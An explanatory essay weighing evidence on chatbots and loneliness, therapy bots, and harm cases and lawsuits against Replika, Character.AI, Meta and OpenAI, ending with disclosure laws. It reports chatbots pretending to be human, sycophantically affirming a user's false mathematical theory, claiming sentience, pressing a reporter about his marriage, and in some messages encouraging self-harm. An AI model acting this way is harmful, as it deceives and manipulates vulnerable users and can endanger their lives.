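In one possible history, 360 of the students were already lonely in January. Lonely students were nearly twice as likely to take up a chatbot, but using one did not change whether anyone was lonely. In another, students took up chatbots regardless of how they felt, and 30 per cent of both future users and non-users were lonely in January. By June, the chatbots had made 60 more of their users lonely. Both histories produce the same June table, and a larger sample would make its percentages more precise without showing which history occurred.

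A third possibility is that something else, such as moving to a new town or falling behind at school, makes students lonely and also gives them a reason to use AI. Common Sense Media found that 56 per cent of children who had trouble staying focused on schoolwork used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they asked about them.

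According to YouGov, the share of Australians who felt lonely fell from 39 to 29 per cent between September 2025 and May 2026, while more of them were talking to chatbots about personal matters. This doesn't show that chatbots cure loneliness, just as the other surveys don't show that they cause it.

### Following the same people for a year

Asking the same people more than once would tell the first two histories apart, because it would show who was lonely in January. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. The researchers examined whether companionship with AI predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later companionship with AI. They also tracked major events in people's lives. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) concludes from the study that talking to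 a chatbot does not make people less lonely, but its headline makes the stronger claim that it makes them lonelier.

The headline overstates what this kind of study can establish, because the order of events rules out only some explanations. For example, a man whose marriage is failing may start talking to a chatbot in March and tell a survey in June that he is lonely. He used the chatbot before he reported loneliness, but the failing marriage explains both. Tracking life events helps researchers account for a divorce that has already happened, but it helps less when only he can see the divorce coming.

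Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data on young people suggest that the link between loneliness and chatbot use runs both ways. That would be more worrying than an effect in one direction, because if loneliness leads someone to a chatbot and the chatbot leaves them a little lonelier, they have more reason to go back to it.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

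Random assignment avoids the problem because people's loneliness doesn't affect which group they are put in. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The study was part of the same project as Phang's analysis of the logs.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of topic: some talked about whatever they liked, some got a personal subject each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. At the end, participants answered questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), emotional dependence on the chatbot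 (1 to 5) and compulsive or "problematic" use.

The table shows the estimated differences at the end of the trial. A minus sign means less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Outcome | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
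| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

All of these are statistically significant but very small. Some are in a surprising direction, since many people would expect an expressive voice to make users more dependent on a chatbot than text does. In the logs, voice conversations set off most of the emotional checks three to ten times as often as text conversations, but those users had chosen whether to speak or type.

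Fang and colleagues adjusted the estimates for how long each person used the chatbot, so they are not purely randomised results. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. If a voice keeps people talking, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjustment removes part of the harm that the voice does. It also makes the groups less alike, because someone who types to ChatGPT for six minutes a day is keener than most text users, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for six minutes is about average. Comparing the two could make the voice look safer than it is. Comparing the groups as assigned, without the adjustment, would show the overall effect of being given a voice.

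The trial's most quoted finding is a correlation. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they spent less time with other people. The researchers assigned the voices and topics, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start makes the result somewhat stronger evidence than a single survey. But the adjustment can't rule out that some people talked to ChatGPT more because they became lonelier during the trial. To test the effect of time, a trial would have to assign people different amounts of daily use, such as ten minutes or an hour.

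On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues don't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because every participant used it, and holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

Other trials did include people who had no chatbot or who talked to another person instead. Guingrich and Graziano had participants either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. In an experiment at the University of British Columbia, which Antipov describes, students' loneliness fell by about 9 per cent when they talked to other students and by 2 per cent when they talked to a chatbot. A few weeks with a chatbot therefore seem to do the average person little harm or good. A few people could still be strongly affected even if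 the average effect is small, and a trial with 183 or even 981 participants will include hardly any of the very heavy users found in ChatGPT's logs.

### Therapy chatbots

The best evidence that chatbots can help comes from programs built to treat a particular problem. In 2017 researchers at Stanford tested Woebot, which led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. People had written its replies in advance, as Weizenbaum had for DOCTOR. Seventy students used either Woebot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks, and symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group.

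Therabot, from Dartmouth College, uses a language model that its developers trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. In a trial published in March 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Therabot group improved by an average of 6.1 points and the waiting list by 2.6, so the chatbot accounts for about 3.5 points. That is a substantial benefit by the standards of treatments for depression. News reports concentrated on a 51 per cent fall in symptoms among users with depression, but some of that fall would have happened without the chatbot.

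A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet. The trial also can't separate the effect of Therabot's methods from the effect of having something attentive to talk to. But it is a fair test of Colby's argument from the 1960s, in which he compared a program with the help patients would otherwise get, often none. Participants also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. This weakens Weizenbaum's claim that a helper must share the patient's experience, at least if relief from symptoms counts as help, though he might have answered that it doesn't count for enough.

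The result doesn't carry over to companion apps or ChatGPT. Therabot's developers designed it to treat people, not to keep them talking, and staff checked its messages during the trial so they could step in if something went wrong. There is much less evidence that general companions prevent serious harm. The Khazanah Research Institute cites a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports deserve attention, but nobody knows what the 30 would have done without it, and a study of current users can't include anyone who died by suicide despite using it.

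### When Replika changed

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play shortly after Italy's data protection authority acted against the company over risks to children. Many users found that companions that had been affectionate for months or years suddenly deflected intimate remarks. Users on Reddit wrote that their partner had gone cold or had died, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. In March Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February.

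The change gave researchers an advantage over a survey because it affected all users at once, on a date none of them had chosen. A sudden shift in what users wrote could therefore hardly be due to who happened to be lonely that week. De Freitas, who later studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes, analysed the posts with colleagues. They found that many users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that these users were more likely to mourn the loss and to value the new version less. In a separate survey, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

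People who post on a forum about Replika are probably more attached to it than most users, so their posts can't show how common such grief was. The posts are still good evidence that some users grieved, because paying customers who lose a feature might complain about it but don't usually mourn it.

The mourning doesn't show that the attachment had been bad for them, since people can grieve for a dog without having been worse off for owning it. But Luka could alter the companion at any time and charge for the parts that people missed. In OpenAI's November 2024 survey, power users were slightly more likely than others to say that a change in ChatGPT's voice or personality would distress them.

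## Individual cases, lawsuits and the laws that followed

Trials with a few hundred participants are too small to include rare harms, so most evidence of them comes from individual cases. The quality of this evidence varies a lot. Some cases have a complete record of the conversation, while others are known from a newspaper interview or one side's account in a lawsuit.

### Flirting for money

In 2007, the psychologist Robert Epstein admitted in *Scientific American Mind* that a program had fooled him for about four months, although he had organised the first Loebner Prize contest, in which judges try to tell programs from humans. He had met "Ivana", apparently a Russian woman, through a dating service, and they exchanged long, affectionate emails. Her emails seldom answered what he had written, which he blamed on her poor English. Eventually he sent her a line of random letters, a test that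 his own contest's rules had prohibited, and she replied with more news of her family.

Later that year the security company PC Tools warned about CyberLover, a Russian program that flirted with people in chat rooms. It could reportedly start relationships with ten people in half an hour, and it compiled a file on each with names, contact details and photographs. PC Tools sold protection against such software, and its warning didn't establish how many people CyberLover had fooled.

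The evidence about Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, is much better because hackers published its data in August 2015 and regulators then investigated. Men had to pay to send messages. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the site's operators told members that some messages came from real women when they came from fake "engager profiles". The law firm Kelley Drye puts the number of these profiles at 24,414 and says staff communicated through them, so people may have written some of the messages. The journalist Annalee Newitz, who analysed the leaked data for Gizmodo, counted more than 70,000 female bots. The two counts may cover different countries or periods.

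The operators paid $1.6 million in December 2016 to settle with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia. The settlement also covered the site's poor security, and the company neither admitted nor denied the charges. Fortune (2016) reports that the company had shut down the fake profiles in the United States in 2014, but some Americans were still exchanging messages with foreign "fembots" in late 2015. Another company, JDI Dating, had paid $616,165 in 2014 over similar practices.

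This deceived the men, who paid because they believed a woman had written to them. The programs could be crude because they only had to fool a customer until he bought credits.

### LaMDA and Sydney

In late 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine began testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google language model, for hateful language. Although he knew he was typing to a program, he came to believe it was sentient. In June 2022 he published a transcript in which LaMDA's output described a deep fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. The company said it had reviewed LaMDA eleven times and that his claims were "wholly unfounded".

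LaMDA did produce those words, but Lemoine had assembled the transcript from several conversations, edited his own side of it, and asked leading questions. In one, he said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and the reply was yes. When Nitasha Tiku of the *Washington Post* asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, the answer was no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. A language model does tend to fit its answers to the way a user addresses it, so Lemoine's explanation applies equally to the answers he received.

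In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a reporter for the *New York Times*, spent two hours testing the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He asked it about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he changed the subject, it soon returned to love. Roose published the whole conversation and wrote that it had unsettled him so much that he had trouble sleeping.

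Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and briefly limited conversations to five exchanges. Sydney's messages look like an attempt to break up Roose's marriage, but nobody has found a goal this would have served. Roose's questions had started a story about a machine with dark secrets, and the model may simply have continued it.

### A chatbot called Eliza

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a health researcher with two children. Already extremely anxious about climate change, he had spent about six weeks confiding in a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai. The chatbot ran on a language model and shared only its name with Weizenbaum's program. His widow showed the newspaper messages that played on his attachment to the chatbot and failed to discourage him from suicide. She believed he would still be alive without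 those conversations.

The messages are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. His widow believes the chatbot caused his death, but nobody has tested that claim in court. Chai's founders said they had added a crisis warning as soon as they heard of the case. One of them told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame the underlying model, which came from another organisation, because Chai itself had tuned the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging.

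### The persona that gave an address

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he was messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created, on Facebook Messenger. According to a Reuters investigation that August, the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, and invited him to visit a street address in New York. He set out one evening to catch a train, fell on the way, and died of his injuries three days later.

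His family kept the messages and Reuters saw them, so the invitation is well established. It is hard to think of another reason for the journey, so the link between the chatbot's words and his actions is clearer than in most of these cases. The fall was an accident. Meta declined to comment on his death or explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real people.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

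Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company had designed its product to have this effect on children. She also sued Google, which had employed Character.AI's two founders and later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

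Character.AI expressed sorrow at the death but disputed the claims, and argued that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. Later that year the company announced it would stop under-18s having open-ended conversations with its characters.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case. Dawn adds that the settlements also cover suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the companies did not disclose the terms. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active in February, before the 90 days had run out. Because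 the case did not go to trial, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that joined it

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the complaint contrasts this with requests for copyrighted material, which OpenAI blocks.

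On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it planned to improve and acknowledged that existing ones could become less reliable in long conversations. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying it was "deeply saddened". In its formal answer in November, OpenAI took a much harder line. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the company attributed any harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and relied on the terms that users accept. OpenAI also said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and, according to PC Gamer, said that it "tries to find fault in everyone else".

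Both sides' facts could be true, because a chatbot can give someone a helpline number many times and still write something dangerous in between. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, but according to The Decoder, it filed the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't weigh the two accounts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promises to argue its case with respect for the people involved and says some of the evidence is too private to publish.

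Other families and users had sued by then, and in February 2026 a judge combined Raine with eleven similar suits. OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation is therefore still at an early stage.

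OpenAI has added alerts for parents and announced a feature that lets a user name someone ChatGPT can notify if the user seems to need support. It also says it now tests its models on simulated long conversations about mental health.

A federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI is proceeding over a chatbot's alleged role in the case of a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another suit, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

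| Case | Where it stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Settled in principle in January 2026, on confidential terms |
| Raine and eleven other suits against OpenAI | Combined in February 2026; lead lawyers appointed in August |
| Federal suit over the killing of a mother by her son | Judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it |
| Suit over the Florida State University shooting | OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss it |
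| Nine states against OpenAI | Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states in October |

The eight suits that states filed against OpenAI on 14 October make a different kind of claim, mainly that the company told parents and others its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also describe ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent. The states share a legal team, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the complaints do not represent eight independent investigations. Four more individuals sued OpenAI the same day, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the twelve in San Francisco.

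### What a single case can prove

A transcript can prove that a chatbot is capable of responses that could lead to harm. These cases show that a commercial chatbot can encourage a suicidal user or invite a confused man to a false address, which someone could reasonably have doubted before 2023. They can also reveal where a safeguard failed, for instance if software flagged a message and no action followed.

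Individual cases can't show how common such failures are. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and some of them will die whatever the chatbot writes. Lawyers and reporters will find the cases with the worst transcripts, and conversations that helped someone don't lead to lawsuits.

It is harder still to know what would have happened without the chatbot, because no one can observe that alternative. In California, though, the plaintiff generally has to show only that the defendant's conduct or product was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. A jury could reasonably find that it was, even for a boy who had other serious troubles. The states may be able to avoid the question of causation, since a claim about misleading safety promises depends mostly on what the company said and knew.

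The rate of harm matters in court too. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A single death shows a risk, but weighing it requires knowing how many users the design harmed and how many it helped. The companies' logs are the best source for these numbers, which is one reason the plaintiffs want them.

### Delusions that grow in long conversations

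In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT a question about pi and ended up believing that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption used by banks. The conversation took about 300 hours over three weeks. According to the *New York Times*, which examined the transcript, he asked more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT kept answering that it was. He stopped believing it after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false. His case is one of the twelve in San Francisco.

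Journalists often call such episodes "AI psychosis". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", because psychosis also involves symptoms such as hallucinations and disorganised speech. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them. Many of these people came from a support group, some had already appeared in the news, and one had died by suicide.

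The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the team developed 28 categories and had a language model apply them to every message. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent of its messages and attributed great importance to users or their ideas in 37.5 per cent. About half the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved a belief that the AI was sentient. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of a character.

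After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, since someone falling in love may both say so and stay longer. The farewell experiment with Jessie is better evidence that a chatbot's words can prolong a conversation, although the effect lasted only a minute or so.

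Two of the researchers checked all 81 messages that the language model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 per cent of the confirmed messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10 per cent. The researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages marked as expressing violent thoughts. They checked only samples from the other categories, where the model's labels matched people's 78 per cent of the time, so the rates in those categories are rough.

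Moore and colleagues included only chat logs with signs of delusion, so their study can't show how often long conversations lead to delusions. It also can't show that the chatbots started the delusions. They cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but some of those patients were presumably ill beforehand. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had.

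A simple calculation shows how agreement could have this effect even on someone who reasons well. A person who treats the chatbot's agreement as evidence should update like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the idea is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his theory is right, or odds of 1 to 99. He assumes a chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of right ideas and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so each agreement doubles his odds. After seven separate agreements the odds are 128 to 99, a probability of 56 per cent, and after ten the probability is 91 per cent. But if the chatbot also agrees with 80 per cent of wrong ideas, its agreement is not evidence for his theory. He should then still put the chance at 1 per cent, and his only mistake is how much he trusts the chatbot.

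In 2026, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of this kind and found that even perfectly rational users could become confident in false ideas. Warning the users about sycophancy did not fully prevent this. Real users, however, can consult someone else, as Brooks did.

Although 81 per cent of these logs were with GPT-4o, the problem has continued in newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how newer chatbots would reply to 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals, and found the same kinds of behaviour. Because an older chatbot had written its side of each history, the test shows how a new model replies once a spiral is under way, but not whether it would have started one.

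### The rules

California passed the first well-known law on chatbot disclosure in 2018, when legislators worried mostly about automated accounts on social media. New York and California regulated companion chatbots in 2025. The European Union's AI Act covers both subjects and also bans some kinds of manipulation.

| Law | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to sell something or influence a vote while deceiving people about its being a bot |
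| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques and is likely to cause significant harm |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Companions must remind users that they are not human, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts with a referral to crisis services |
| California's companion law | January 2026 | Companies must disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and publish a plan for handling suicidal users |
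| EU AI Act, disclosure | August 2026 | Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

The 2019 law applies only to someone who uses a bot and intends to mislead people about its identity, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so make a sale or influence a vote. It would cover a program that wrote Ashley Madison's messages, but not staff who typed them under a false name. It would not cover Sydney, because Sydney wasn't trying to sell anything.

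New York requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors. The company must also suggest that these users take a break, and must have measures to keep sexual content away from them. California lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York the attorney general enforces the law.

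The European ban comes closest to the concept of manipulation. It covers techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. To be banned, a technique must materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. A separate clause bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

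The Act addresses the problem of intent by covering techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system might learn such techniques in training without anyone intending it to. The requirement of significant harm is probably the bigger obstacle. The gym's chatbot might well impair a member's judgement by making her feel guilty about her trainer, but a few more months of membership fees would hardly count as significant harm. A companion that used guilt to keep a suicidal teenager away from his family would be a much stronger case.

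In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The companies' answers could include information that outside researchers have been unable to get.

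### Would knowing have helped?

Most of these laws rely at least partly on telling people that they are talking to a program, but most of the people in these cases already knew that, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she used ELIZA.

| Person | Did they know it was a program? |
|---|---|
| Epstein, writing to Ivana | No |
| Ashley Madison's customers | No |
| Lemoine and Roose | Yes |
| The Belgian man | Apparently yes |
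| Sewell Setzer | Yes, according to the *New York Times* |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Apparently not, despite a label |
| Adam Raine | Yes, as far as anyone has suggested |
| Brooks | Yes |

Disclosure works against fraud because few men would have paid to answer an engager profile that carried a notice saying no woman was behind it. A company that depends on the deception therefore won't display one voluntarily. But a notice can fail even against deception, as it did in Wongbandue's case. Meta's chat window had a line at the top saying that AI had generated the messages, but the line scrolled out of sight, and the chatbot kept telling him that it was real. A rule against false claims to be human would have addressed this more directly than a label.

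A notice would only have repeated what the others already knew, and in Cheng's experiments an AI label did not make flattery any less influential. A reminder timed to appear after three hours would also seldom have appeared, because the typical conversation in Moore's logs had only 14 messages, even though some of these people exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months.

Rules about how a chatbot behaves, such as the crisis plans in the New York and California laws, are therefore more relevant to these cases than rules about what it is. Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from expressing love or friendship, or claiming to be sentient. That would remove something many users enjoy without harm, and Moore's 19 logs can't show how many people it would protect. It also wouldn't have helped Brooks much, because his delusion was about mathematics.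 He repeatedly asked whether his theory was real, and he needed the chatbot to tell him it wasn't.
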